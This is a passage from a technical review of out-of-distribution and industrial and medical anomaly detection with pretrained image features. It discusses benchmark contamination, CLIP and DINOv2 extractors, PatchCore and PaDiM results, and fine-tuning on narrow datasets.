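### Measuring distance in the frozen features

Miyai and colleagues propose using the probe only to classify ID images and detecting OOD images with a kNN score applied directly to the frozen features. An OOD image may fall inside an ID region but still be far from every training image, and kNN can detect that distance.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and ImageNet-30 as the OOD data, the kNN score reached at least 99.95% on all seven networks. MoCo v2 rose from 49.2% to 100%, iBOT from 55.5% to 99.95% and DINO from 56.6% to 100%. These results are probably too high, because a distance score could separate the enlarged CIFAR images from the ImageNet photographs by sharpness alone.

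The same researchers also tested ordinary photographs as the ID data, where sharpness is a less likely explanation. On Food-101, which contains photos of dishes, the kNN score raised MoCo v2 from 68.7% to 99.8%. On Caltech-101, which contains photos of objects, it raised MoCo v2 from 85.4% to 96.4% but left the supervised transformer at 98.6%. Caltech-101 is the more informative test because both its ID and OOD images show assorted objects, and the kNN score still helps there, though the gains are smaller.

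The kNN score did worse than MSP when both datasets were low-resolution. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the supervised ResNet-50 scored 81.6% with kNN and 88.3% with MSP. Miyai and colleagues suggest that the pretrained networks lack information about low-resolution images. But CIFAR-100 closely resembles CIFAR-10 in content, so the task may simply be harder for a distance score.

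ViM, which combines features and logits, worked well in both cases. It reached about 90% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on ImageNet-30 with all four ResNets, the highest average of the twelve detection scores tested.

These results also help explain why Xiao and colleagues found self-supervised features so effective for one-class detection. Their detector measured distances in the frozen features, so it avoided the linear-probe setup in which self-supervised networks did badly.

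### Does ImageNet-21K help only with the classes it contains?

Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference in how much ImageNet-21K pretraining lowered FPR95 between NINCO's OOD classes that are in ImageNet-21K and those that are not. With help from an ImageNet-21K classifier, they checked each of the 64 OOD classes against ImageNet-21K's 21,843 classes and found matches for 55. If pretraining helped mainly by teaching the network those classes, FPR95 should have fallen more on the 55 than on the other nine.

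Their detailed results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Each cell in the table gives the average FPR95 (%) over the seven pairs of networks compared earlier, first without ImageNet-21K pretraining and then with it.

| Score | Nine classes not in ImageNet-21K | 55 classes in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.5 → 65.4 | 68.9 → 55.0 |
| Energy | 77.6 → 61.7 | 79.8 → 48.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 61.7 → 40.4 | 67.8 → 54.3 |
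| Relative Mahalanobis | 56.5 → 42.6 | 60.6 → 47.3 |

For MSP and energy, which use only the logits, the improvement was about twice as large on classes that ImageNet-21K contains as on the nine it lacks. MSP showed this pattern in all seven pairs of networks. For the Mahalanobis score, the improvement was larger on the nine missing classes, and for the relative Mahalanobis score it was about the same in both groups.

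Overlap therefore can't explain the whole gain, and we see no sign that it inflates the gain for distance scores. It may inflate the gain for logit-based scores, which would fit Miyai and colleagues' explanation, since ImageNet-21K pretraining uses labels and should keep the OOD classes in its data in compact groups.

Nine classes are too few for a firm conclusion, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the two groups also differ in difficulty. Their networks were also all fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so the check provides little evidence about frozen self-supervised extractors.

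The effect of overlap is clearer when a detector trains on outliers, as in outlier exposure. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that this method scored near the maximum on standard small benchmarks but struggled on larger ones. They measured distances in feature space and attributed much of the method's success to the similarity between the outliers used in training and the OOD images used in testing. They also found it hard to collect outliers that represent everything a large-scale classifier might encounter.

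### When OOD test images contain ID objects

Test sets can also include images mislabeled as OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the main OOD test datasets for ImageNet-1K for objects that belong to one of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

| OOD dataset | Images containing an ID object |
|---|---|
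| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from the choice of classes. Places includes hayfields, although hay is an ImageNet-1K class. The largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly overlaps with ImageNet's mushrooms. Other contamination is incidental, such as a plate in a photograph of a table knife or a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

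Filtering by class name doesn't solve the problem. ImageNet-21K has a class called "police dog" that is formally separate from every dog breed in ImageNet-1K, but most of its pictures show German shepherds.

Contamination penalises stronger networks for correctly recognising ImageNet-1K objects in images labelled OOD. In one photograph from these datasets, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges. The flying fox is OOD, but orange is an ImageNet-1K class. A vision transformer identified the oranges with high confidence, so the benchmark counted the image as a missed detection. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a correct detection.

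Enough of these cases can reverse a ranking. Suppose 57 of 100 supposedly OOD images contain ID objects, about the same share as in Species, and two networks accept the following numbers as ID:

| | Stronger network | Weaker network |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of the 57 images with ID objects | 50 | 30 |
| Accepted, of the 43 images that are really OOD | 9 | 20 |
| FPR95 reported by the benchmark | 59% | 50% |
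| FPR95 on the images that are really OOD | 21% | 47% |

The weaker network appears to be the better detector, although it misses more than twice as many of the real OOD images. Even a perfect detector would have a reported FPR95 of 54%, because it would correctly accept 95% of the images with ID objects.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, a vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contaminated images had therefore made the Mahalanobis score's advantage over MSP look smaller than it was. Since pretrained networks are usually more accurate, contamination probably makes the benefit of pretraining look smaller too.

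Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement. Of its 64 classes, 35 come from Species, 18 from four other collections of places, food, household objects and items found in nursing homes, one from ImageNet-21K, and ten from images newly gathered online. The team first checked each class against dictionary definitions, species classifications and Wikipedia, and rejected those that matched any keyword for an ImageNet-1K class. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because "orangutan" is a keyword for an ImageNet class, even though that class's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species.

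They then inspected every image themselves and removed those with a visible or possible ID object. They also removed images that didn't show the OOD class, such as photographs of animal tracks. To help them remember 1,000 classes, they displayed a vision transformer's five best guesses beside each image. This may slightly favour networks similar to that transformer, because the researchers were more likely to notice objects it recognised.

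For ImageNet-1K, *OpenOOD v1.5* still uses a contaminated dataset, SSB-hard, as near-OOD data alongside NINCO. The audit found ID objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard sample. The benchmark sorted datasets into near and far by how difficult they were for detectors. Contamination makes a dataset look more difficult, so it may have contributed to SSB-hard's classification as near-OOD. SSB-hard also takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that collection has already trained on the OOD classes.

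A different mistake, labelling data the network trained on as OOD, can push AUROC below chance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that labelled memos as OOD, although the network had trained on memos and the detector still had them among its ID examples. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, and it rose to 91.1% after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network. On the same data, the kNN score's AUROC rose from 63.4% to 92.4%.

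Balachandran suggests suspecting this error when a classifier given the labels separates the supposed OOD class almost perfectly but detectors without the labels do badly. Of 24 standard dataset pairs checked, only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 showed this pattern. That pair is difficult even without the error, so standard benchmarks appear to be free of it.

### Pretraining on web data

ImageNet has a published list of classes, so researchers can check it for overlap. That is much harder for CLIP, whose image and text networks were trained together to match 400 million web images with their captions. Miyai and colleagues assume that most everyday photographs resemble something in such a collection.

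A linear probe trained on CLIP's image features had the same weakness as the self-supervised ImageNet networks. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and ImageNet-30 as the OOD data, MSP scored 68.0% with CLIP and 93.4% with a supervised ImageNet transformer of the same size, although CLIP's probe was the more accurate classifier. MSP scored 73.5% with OpenCLIP, a version trained on about two billion images.

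The kNN score raised CLIP's result to almost 100% on this pair, where sharpness may again have helped. With Caltech-101 as the ID data, it raised a smaller CLIP network's result only from 86.4% to 90.4%, still below the 97.5% that the supervised ResNet-50 reached on the same test with MSP.

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that the choice of web dataset for training CLIP affected OOD detection more than the number of images in it. The comparison used CLIP without a probe, matching each image to the names of the ID classes.

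Even a huge pretraining dataset covers some categories better than others. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2 performed poorly on certain categories, possibly because its pretraining data contained few examples of them. In *What Remains OOD?* (2026), Luo, Yang and colleagues tested 37 networks that match images with text, using 560 concepts and about 31,000 images chosen to be unlike common ImageNet classes. They counted a concept as recognised if the match between the image and the concept's name scored above a threshold. They set that threshold using 2,000 reference images, three-quarters of them everyday photographs and the rest handwritten digits.

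Recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% across the networks. Newer networks were not reliably better, as those released in 2024 averaged 74.6% and those released in 2025 averaged 72.5%. Many of the images came from web searches, so some failures may reflect poor search results. Luo and colleagues also did not check which concepts appeared in each network's training data, so the test shows gaps in recognition but not their cause.

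Overlap can distort tests of text-based detectors in particular, some of which compare each image with the names of the ID classes and with names or phrases for things outside them. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* warns that such a detector may simply recognise an OOD class from its pretraining data, which would inflate its score without showing that it can detect something new. The survey recommends testing on specialised images instead, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs.

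## Does the gain survive on images that look nothing like ImageNet?

In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) used frozen ImageNet features to detect defects in manufactured products, with an AUROC of 95.8%. They expected worse results on images less like natural photographs, such as medical ones.

DN2's results on aerial photographs were an early sign that this might be too pessimistic. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, cites them, along with results on scientific images, as evidence that pretrained features work on images not found in ImageNet. The anomalies in those tests were whole images of the wrong class, as in the tests on everyday photographs.

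Specialist tests often use images that look different from ImageNet's and also change what counts as an anomaly, which may be a scratch or a diseased lung instead of the wrong kind of object. A detector that fails because of the images' appearance probably needs different features, but one that fails because of the kind of anomaly may only need a better way of comparing the features it has.

### Scoring an image patch by patch

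MVTec AD, a widely used benchmark for industrial inspection, covers 15 products and materials, such as bottles, screws and carpet. Each has about 240 training images without defects. The 1,725 test images include some with scratches, burns or missing components.

A scratch may cover less than 1% of an image, so averaging features over the whole image dilutes its effect. SPADE, an early detector, averages last-layer features from a Wide ResNet-50 this way and computes a kNN score from them. It reached an AUROC of 85.5%.

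Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image. Patch-level detectors score every patch separately and use the highest score for the whole image. Suppose an image has 784 patches, normal patches score 1, and a scratch gives two patches a score of 10. The scratch raises the average score from 1 to only 1.02, but it raises the maximum to 10. The patch scores also form a map showing where the defect is.

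*PaDiM* (Defard, Setkov and colleagues, 2020) compares each patch with patches at the same location in the training images. It joins the feature vectors from three layers of a frozen ImageNet network, then gives each test patch a Mahalanobis score using a separate mean and covariance for each location.

PaDiM works best when every product sits in the same position. Defard and colleagues tested it on a version of MVTec AD with random rotations of up to 10 degrees and random crops. Its pixel AUROC fell from 97.5% to 92.2%, and its PRO score, which measures how much of each defect its anomaly map covers, fell from 92.1% to 73.1%. PRO gives small defects the same weight as large ones, so it often reveals weaknesses that don't show up in pixel AUROC.

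PatchCore, the detector that Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced, depends less on alignment. It collects patch features from all the training images in one memory bank and compares each test patch with the whole bank, regardless of location:

$$s(x)=\max_{p\in P(x)}\;\min_{m\in M}\lVert p-m\rVert$$

Here *P(x)* is the set of patch vectors from the test image and *M* is the memory bank. PatchCore first averages each vector with its neighbours in a 3-by-3 window, so that the vector also describes some of the patch's surroundings. It then raises the final score if the closest stored patch is itself unusual.

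Most stored patches are nearly identical, so PatchCore builds a smaller bank by repeatedly adding the patch furthest from those already chosen. Keeping 1% of the patches cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds and lowered AUROC only from 99.1% to 99.0%.

| Detector | Frozen extractor | What it compares | AUROC on MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | None | Each image with the network's reconstruction of it | 81.8% |
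| Patch SVDD | None | Patches | 92.1% |
| SPADE | Wide ResNet-50 | Whole-image averages from the last layer | 85.5% |
| Rippel and colleagues | EfficientNet-B4 | Whole-image averages from nine levels | 95.8% |
| PaDiM | Wide ResNet-50 | Patches at the same location | 95.3% |
| PaDiM | EfficientNet-B5 | Patches at the same location | 97.9% |
| PatchCore | Wide ResNet-50 | Patches at any location | 99.1% |

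The autoencoder and Patch SVDD learn their features from the normal images alone. Patch SVDD, at 92.1%, is the fairer baseline for PatchCore because both work on patches. Much of the gap between the autoencoder and PatchCore therefore probably comes from the method of comparison, and pretraining may account for about seven points. That is still a large gain when the baseline is already above 90%. With the threshold that gave the best results on the test set, PatchCore misclassified only 42 of the 1,725 images.

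PatchCore also needs little data. With one-fifth of the normal training images, it still matched the best earlier results.

### Why pretrained features reveal defects

Rippel and colleagues offer an explanation for why features learned from normal images alone do worse. At the best level of their network, they removed the directions in feature space along which normal images vary least. These directions together accounted for only 1% of the variance, but AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.4% without them. When they kept only those directions, AUROC was 96.1%.

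The features that reveal defects hardly vary among normal products, so training only on normal images does little to teach a network those features. ImageNet training can teach them, because a property that is constant across good bottles, such as an unbroken edge, varies widely across photographs in general.

An experiment by Defard and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They reduced PaDiM's patch vectors from 448 features to 100, either by choosing features at random or by keeping the directions with the most variance. Pixel AUROC was 96.7% with the random features and 93.5% with the highest-variance directions.

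### Which layers transfer best

On MVTec AD, Rippel and colleagues got the worst results from the earliest layers of the network and the best from layers fairly late in it. With EfficientNet-B4, AUROC was 60.3% at the first of nine levels, 82.1% at the fifth, 96.7% at the seventh and 93.1% at the last. This might seem surprising, because early layers respond to edges and textures, and edges occur in all kinds of images, while late layers respond more to whole objects.

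The early layers may have done worse partly because Rippel and colleagues averaged the features at each level over the whole image. PaDiM keeps the locations separate, and its results differed much less between layers. With a ResNet-18, the first, second and third blocks of layers reached pixel AUROCs of 94.8%, 95.7% and 95.7% when used alone. Joining all three raised the figure to 97.1%. These numbers measure localisation, so they are not directly comparable with Rippel and colleagues' whole-image figures.

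Roth and colleagues leave out the last block because its coarse grid loses detail about small defects and its features are specialised for telling ImageNet's classes apart. In their tests, the second and third of the four blocks worked best together.

For surveillance video, PatchCore used the third and fourth blocks instead, on the grounds that street scenes are closer to ImageNet's photographs. It reached a pixel AUROC of 91.8%. PaDiM had reached 91.2% with the first three blocks of a smaller network, so the result is weak evidence that the later layers were needed.

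The choice of score can matter as much as the layer. At the seventh level of EfficientNet-B4, the Mahalanobis score reached 96.7%, but the plain distance to the average normal image reached only 82.9%. SPADE may therefore have done poorly partly because it uses plain distances, which give little weight to the directions that reveal defects.

### Harder industrial images

Many of the products in MVTec AD are ordinary objects, centred and well lit, so it is a mild test of unfamiliar appearance. Roth and colleagues also tested PatchCore on photographs of magnetic tiles, which vary in lighting and size. PatchCore reached an AUROC of 97.9%, against 76.6% for GANomaly, a detector trained from scratch. DifferNet, which also uses pretrained features, reached 97.7%.

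By 2025, the best detectors differed by less than a point on older benchmarks. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, therefore collected more than 8,000 images in eight harder settings, including transparent and overlapping objects, unusual lighting, products that vary a lot even without defects, and extremely small defects. The average PRO score of the leading detectors they tested was below 60%.

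In *SuperAD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a PRO score of 53.8% for PatchCore on this dataset, compared with about 93% on the original MVTec AD. The drop is partly due to a stricter measure. PRO averages over thresholds, and the new version includes only those that flag at most 5% of normal pixels, while the old one allowed up to 30%.

Zhang and colleagues also built their own memory-bank detector, using frozen DINOv2 features and 16 reference images per product. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) replaced DINOv2 with DINOv3, used patches from all the training images, and varied the images' brightness to prepare for changes in lighting. The table gives pixel-level F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 100%.

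| Product | PatchCore | DINOv2 detector | DINOv3 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 11.5% | 77.4% | 88.5% |
| Rice | 3.8% | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| Walnuts | 1.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Fruit jelly | 8.7% | 41.3% | 68.0% |
| Vial | 2.3% | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| Sheet metal | 1.8% | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| Wall plugs | 0.0% | 13.7% | 26.4% |
| Can | 0.3% | 17.3% | 11.6% |
| Mean | 3.7% | 47.8% | 57.4% |

PatchCore trails the DINOv2 detector by far more on F1 than on PRO. The DINOv2 detector's PRO score was 60.5%, less than seven points above PatchCore's, but its F1 score was 13 times as high. F1 depends on a single threshold, which Zhang and colleagues chose using labelled defects from a public test set. A poor threshold may account for much of PatchCore's low F1. Labelled defects aren't essential for a good threshold. Roming and colleagues set theirs by taking a high percentile of the scores on held-out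 normal images and multiplying it by a constant.

Thresholds had already been a problem on the original MVTec AD. Rippel and colleagues assumed that normal features follow a Gaussian distribution and used this to calculate a threshold meant to flag 4.6% of normal images. With EfficientNet-B4, it flagged 56.0% of them, even though the AUROC was 97.1%. With the smaller EfficientNet-B0, it flagged 19.3%.

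MVTec AD 2 includes a second test set that shows the same scenes under a mix of familiar and new lighting, which changes the images' appearance but not the defects. The DINOv3 detector was prepared for new lighting, and its mean F1 fell only from 57.4% to 54.4%, though its F1 on the can fell from 11.6% to 0.4%. The mean F1 of EfficientAD, which lacked these preparations, fell from 15.4% to 8.0%.

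The differences between products are much larger than the average effect of lighting, and the detector uses the same extractor for all of them. The kind of defect explains some of these differences. According to Roming and colleagues, their detector reliably finds large defects, such as a piece of fabric lying on top of the main sheet, but often misses thin scratches on metal and a single hair in fruit jelly. Size alone doesn't explain the misses, because the detector also finds very small defects in rice and walnuts. The can probably scores low both because some of its defects are barely visible to people and because its reflective surface complicates its appearance.

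A newer extractor does not always help. *MATCH* (2026) compares an ImageNet-era Wide ResNet with a small version of DINOv3 on *Real-IAD*, an industrial dataset. The Wide ResNet gave similar or better results with less computation.

Further training aimed at anomaly detection can improve features that were learned from general photographs. *ADPretrain* (2025) trains DINOv2's features this way and tests them on VisA, another industrial dataset. PatchCore's AUROC rose from 82.8% to 92.9%, but PaDiM's rose only from 91.7% to 93.1%. The general-purpose features had therefore worked well with PaDiM but poorly with PatchCore.

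### Missing parts and wrong combinations

Both memory-bank detectors often miss defects in which something is absent, such as a piece broken off a wall plug. Roming and colleagues also report this for an empty vial. This is probably because the spot where the missing part should be looks like ordinary background, which is common in the memory bank. PaDiM might detect the gap, because it models what is normal at each location, but only if every product lies in the same position, and the wall plugs lie in random heaps.

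MVTec, the company behind these benchmarks, distinguishes structural anomalies, such as scratches and dents, from logical anomalies, which break a rule about what an image should contain. For example, a required object may be missing, or a permitted object may be in the wrong place. The MVTec LOCO AD dataset covers both kinds with 3,644 images from five categories.

Hoshen gives the example of a product that should contain two screws, two washers and two nuts. A nail in place of a screw is a structural anomaly, which a patch-level detector can find. An image with two screws, one washer and three nuts is a logical anomaly. Every patch in it resembles a stored patch, so its highest patch score may be no higher than a normal image's.

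A different comparison can solve this without better features. The method that Hoshen describes summarises all the feature vectors in an image together:

1. Choose 500 random directions in feature space.
2. Measure how far each region's feature vector extends along each direction.
3. Make a histogram of these values for each direction.
4. Join the histograms into one long vector and apply a kNN score to it.

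An extra nut raises the histogram counts where nuts usually fall, and a missing washer lowers them elsewhere. Hoshen reports that this method had the best overall accuracy on MVTec LOCO AD at the time. The features already contained the information about nuts and washers, but the patch-by-patch comparison did not use it.

### Chest X-rays and retinal scans

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila tested Rippel and colleagues' prediction directly in *Pretrained Features are Effective for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Images*. They used the same method, with a frozen EfficientNet-B0 as the extractor. The method averages the features at each level over the image, computes a Mahalanobis score for each level, and adds the scores.

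Three tests used normal scans as the ID data. In two, the OOD data were artificially corrupted scans, either chest X-rays or OCT images, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. In the third, the detector had to separate healthy chest X-rays from diseased ones.

| Test | Best earlier detector | Frozen EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted retinal scans | 96.3% (DDV) | 97.5% |
| Corrupted chest X-rays | 82.4% (DDV) | 99.6% |
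| Diseased chest X-rays | 87.8% (MemDAE) | 88.8% |

The frozen features did best in all three tests, but the size of the gain depended on the anomaly. On chest X-rays, they led by 17 points for corruption and by only one point for disease. The detector found corrupted X-rays almost perfectly, so the images' unfamiliar appearance evidently didn't stop the features from working. Disease is harder to detect because its signs can be subtle and healthy chests also vary. The retinal test covered only corruption, so it provides no evidence about eye disease.

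Doorenbos and colleagues took the baseline results from earlier papers, which makes the one-point lead on disease uncertain. They also did not test an extractor pretrained on medical images, so their results show that ImageNet features can compete with earlier medical detectors, but not that ImageNet is the best source of features for X-rays. They suggest adapting the features to medical images as a next step.

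They also repeated the tests with larger versions of the network. The table includes Rippel and colleagues' results on MVTec AD for comparison. All figures are AUROCs except those for ImageNet accuracy.

| Test | B0 | B3 | B5 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.3% | 81.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| MVTec AD | 90.6% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Corrupted retinal scans | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
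| Corrupted chest X-rays | 99.6% | 99.3% | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Diseased chest X-rays | 88.8% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 85.1% |

On MVTec AD, performance improved with network size until the very largest networks. On corrupted chest X-rays, AUROC fell by almost 13 points between B0 and B7. Rippel and colleagues suspect that the most complex networks become too specialised for ImageNet. Larger networks also output more features, which makes the covariance matrix harder to estimate. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

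*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* recommends choosing an extractor by its ImageNet accuracy. It bases this on tests on MVTec AD, an industrial inspection dataset, where ImageNet accuracy was closely related to detection performance. On chest X-rays, following that advice would have meant choosing the worst of the eight EfficientNets for detecting corruption.

### New equipment or a new kind of cell?

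*OpenMIBOOD*, the set of medical benchmarks by Gutbrod and colleagues, tests 24 detection scores on classifiers trained for three tasks:

- In the microscope benchmark, the classifier separates dividing cells from lookalikes and from other tissue. The near-OOD images come from other types of tumour, in people and dogs, and most also come from other scanners or laboratories.
- In the surgery benchmark, it identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. The near-OOD images show other instruments, mostly in other operations.
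- In the brain benchmark, it separates healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease using MRI scans. The near-OOD images show strokes, tumours or a different type of scan.

Gutbrod and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each network, starting the first two from ImageNet-1K weights and the third from weights trained on Kinetics, a collection of video clips. They did not train any network from scratch, so the benchmark cannot measure what pretraining added. It does show which ways of using the resulting features work on medical images.

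| Score | Microscope | Surgery | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| kNN | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% |

These are AUROCs on near-OOD data. The scores based on logits were close to chance or below it, although the classifiers worked reasonably well on their own tasks. One cause was overconfidence on OOD images. The surgery classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled an ID image as a grasper, a common type of instrument, but 94% when it gave the same label to images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. The features of these OOD images lay close to those of the grasper class.

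On ordinary photographs, by contrast, logit-based scores tended to beat feature-based ones. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so their features may form tighter groups that suit distance scores. They found that brightness varied less in the microscope and surgery images than in ImageNet's, but did not test whether this explains the difference.

The classifier's task also determines which changes its features record. Light smoke from surgical tools was hard to detect, often because it appeared only in parts of the image without instruments. Training a network to identify instruments does little to make its features represent smoke in the background. Gutbrod and colleagues expect that smoke would affect the features more if the task were to identify organs.

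The Mahalanobis score that combines several layers was by far the best, but it had the advantage of layer weights learned from validation data that included examples of the near-OOD datasets. A hospital would rarely have such examples.

The score separated cells from the ID data almost perfectly when they came from another species, scanner and laboratory, but did much worse on a different type of cell when all three were the same. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the score relies heavily on changes in basic properties such as colour and edges, which early layers capture. A detector that flags images from a new scanner may therefore still miss a new type of cell.

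## Why do the features miss new classes within a narrow field, and does fine-tuning fix it?

Even the best detector in Gutbrod and colleagues' microscope benchmark did much worse when only the type of cell was new. Researchers can study this weakness separately with adjacent OOD data, the withheld classes of a single dataset.

In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell withheld a quarter of the classes, chosen at random three times. Their datasets cover seven facial expressions, 101 dishes, and 196 kinds of car that differ in make, model and year. In the facial expression dataset, the same face can appear with both a known and a withheld expression, so only the expression separates ID from OOD.

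| Detector (AUROC, %) | Expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with labels, MSP | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning, kNN | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| ResNet-50 trained to predict rotation, kNN | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| CLIPN, lowest of three scores | 44.2 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| CLIPN, highest of three scores | 58.7 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

The detectors trained on the images without labels were close to chance on expressions and cars. The contrastive one did well when the OOD images came from a different dataset, with an AUROC of 99.7% for faces as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. It also did much better on the adjacent test on CIFAR-10 than on expressions and cars, probably because aeroplanes and dogs look less alike than two faces do. Its AUROC on that test was 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for the labelled classifier.

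CLIPN is a pretrained detector based on CLIP that compares images with class names and needs no training on the target images. Its best scores beat the labelled classifier's on cars and food, but on expressions all three of its scores were well below the classifier's 70.8%. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute the difference to CC3M, the captioned web images used to train CLIPN. Its captions often give a car's make and model, and the photographs they accompany are much like those in the test. Images captioned "angry" often show no human face, and one shows a fist. This explanation is based on inspecting examples, but it fits Miyai and colleagues' finding with ImageNet that pretraining data can strongly affect what a detector finds.

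### The label-blindness theorem

Yang, Yu and Desell also give a theoretical reason for the failures of detectors trained without labels. Their argument uses mutual information, written *I*(*a*; *b*), which measures in bits how much knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. It is zero if the two are unrelated.

Suppose an image *x* has two independent parts, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. The network's training task *y*<sub>1</sub>, such as predicting a rotation, depends only on *x*<sub>1</sub>. The classes *y*<sub>2</sub>, such as facial expressions, depend only on *x*<sub>2</sub>. The theorem treats training as a compromise between keeping little information about the image and keeping enough for the task, which means minimising

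$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y_1)$$

Here *z* is the feature vector and β sets the balance. A network that performs its task perfectly while keeping as little as possible then has

$$I(x_2;z)=0\quad\text{and therefore}\quad I(y_2;z)=0$$

Its features contain no information about expressions, so no score computed from them can separate known expressions from new ones. Choosing different classes as in-distribution doesn't help either, because selecting images by expression gives no information about *x*<sub>1</sub>.

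Real training tasks and classes are rarely completely independent, so for most cases the argument relies on Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for any method that predicts a class from limited information. With four equally common classes, identifying the class takes two bits. Any classifier must be wrong at least 75% of the time if the features supply neither bit, and at least about 19% of the time if they supply one.

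Yang, Yu and Desell note that the theorem does not extend to pretraining, because pretraining can use labels. We therefore can't use it to predict what an ImageNet classifier will miss, or to prove anything about CLIPN, which learned from captions. Yang, Yu and Desell also note that label blindness is sometimes harmless, as when a system that only has to find disease of any kind treats a new disease as a familiar one.

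### Frozen and fine-tuned features on narrow datasets

In a larger study, *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues tested pretrained networks directly on 11 datasets that each cover one narrow field: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. They withheld a third of the classes as in-domain OOD data. Their out-of-domain data were handwritten digits, street numbers, textures, scenes, chest X-rays and three sets of small everyday photographs.

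The FPR95 figures mean something different from those in most papers. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, sets the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images and reports the share of ID images flagged by mistake. The earlier study appears to do the same, since it treats the false-alarm rate on ordinary images as a lower bound on FPR95. Lower is still better, and guessing still gives 95%.

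The table gives averages over ten of the datasets. Yang and colleagues left out rocks as an outlier.

| Features | Score | FPR95, withheld classes | FPR95, other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | kNN | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | kNN | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Fine-tuned ImageNet ResNet-50 | MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned ImageNet ResNet-50 | kNN | 64.4% | 25.8% |
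| Fine-tuned ImageNet ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |

The frozen features separated images from other fields almost perfectly but did poorly on new classes. Fine-tuning improved detection of new classes but worsened detection of other fields. The two rows for DINOv2 with kNN isolate this effect, because they use the same original network and score. The effect was uneven across datasets. Each cell gives the AUROC with frozen features, then with fine-tuned ones.

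| ID data | Withheld classes | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 53.0 → 72.4% | 99.9 → 82.2% |
| Playing cards | 52.8 → 68.2% | 98.8 → 91.4% |
| Colon tissue | 73.0 → 91.8% | 99.9 → 99.6% |
| Satellite images | 73.4 → 92.6% | 99.9 → 94.7% |
| Clothing | 78.4 → 80.1% | 99.2 → 97.7% |
| Food | 67.5 → 69.4% | 99.6 → 83.1% |
| Waste | 62.4 → 64.1% | 99.9 → 85.5% |
| Plant leaves | 81.4 → 96.0% | 99.9 → 99.2% |
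| Rocks | 58.2 → 57.8% | 98.0 → 66.0% |
| Kidney tissue | 58.7 → 60.0% | 99.9 → 99.7% |
| Yoga poses | 57.8 → 66.4% | 99.3 → 78.0% |

On butterflies, cards, colon tissue, satellite images and leaves, fine-tuning raised the AUROC for withheld classes by about 15 to 19 points. For colon tissue and leaves, it barely worsened detection on other fields. But on clothing, food, waste and kidney tissue the gain was less than two points, and on rocks there was none.

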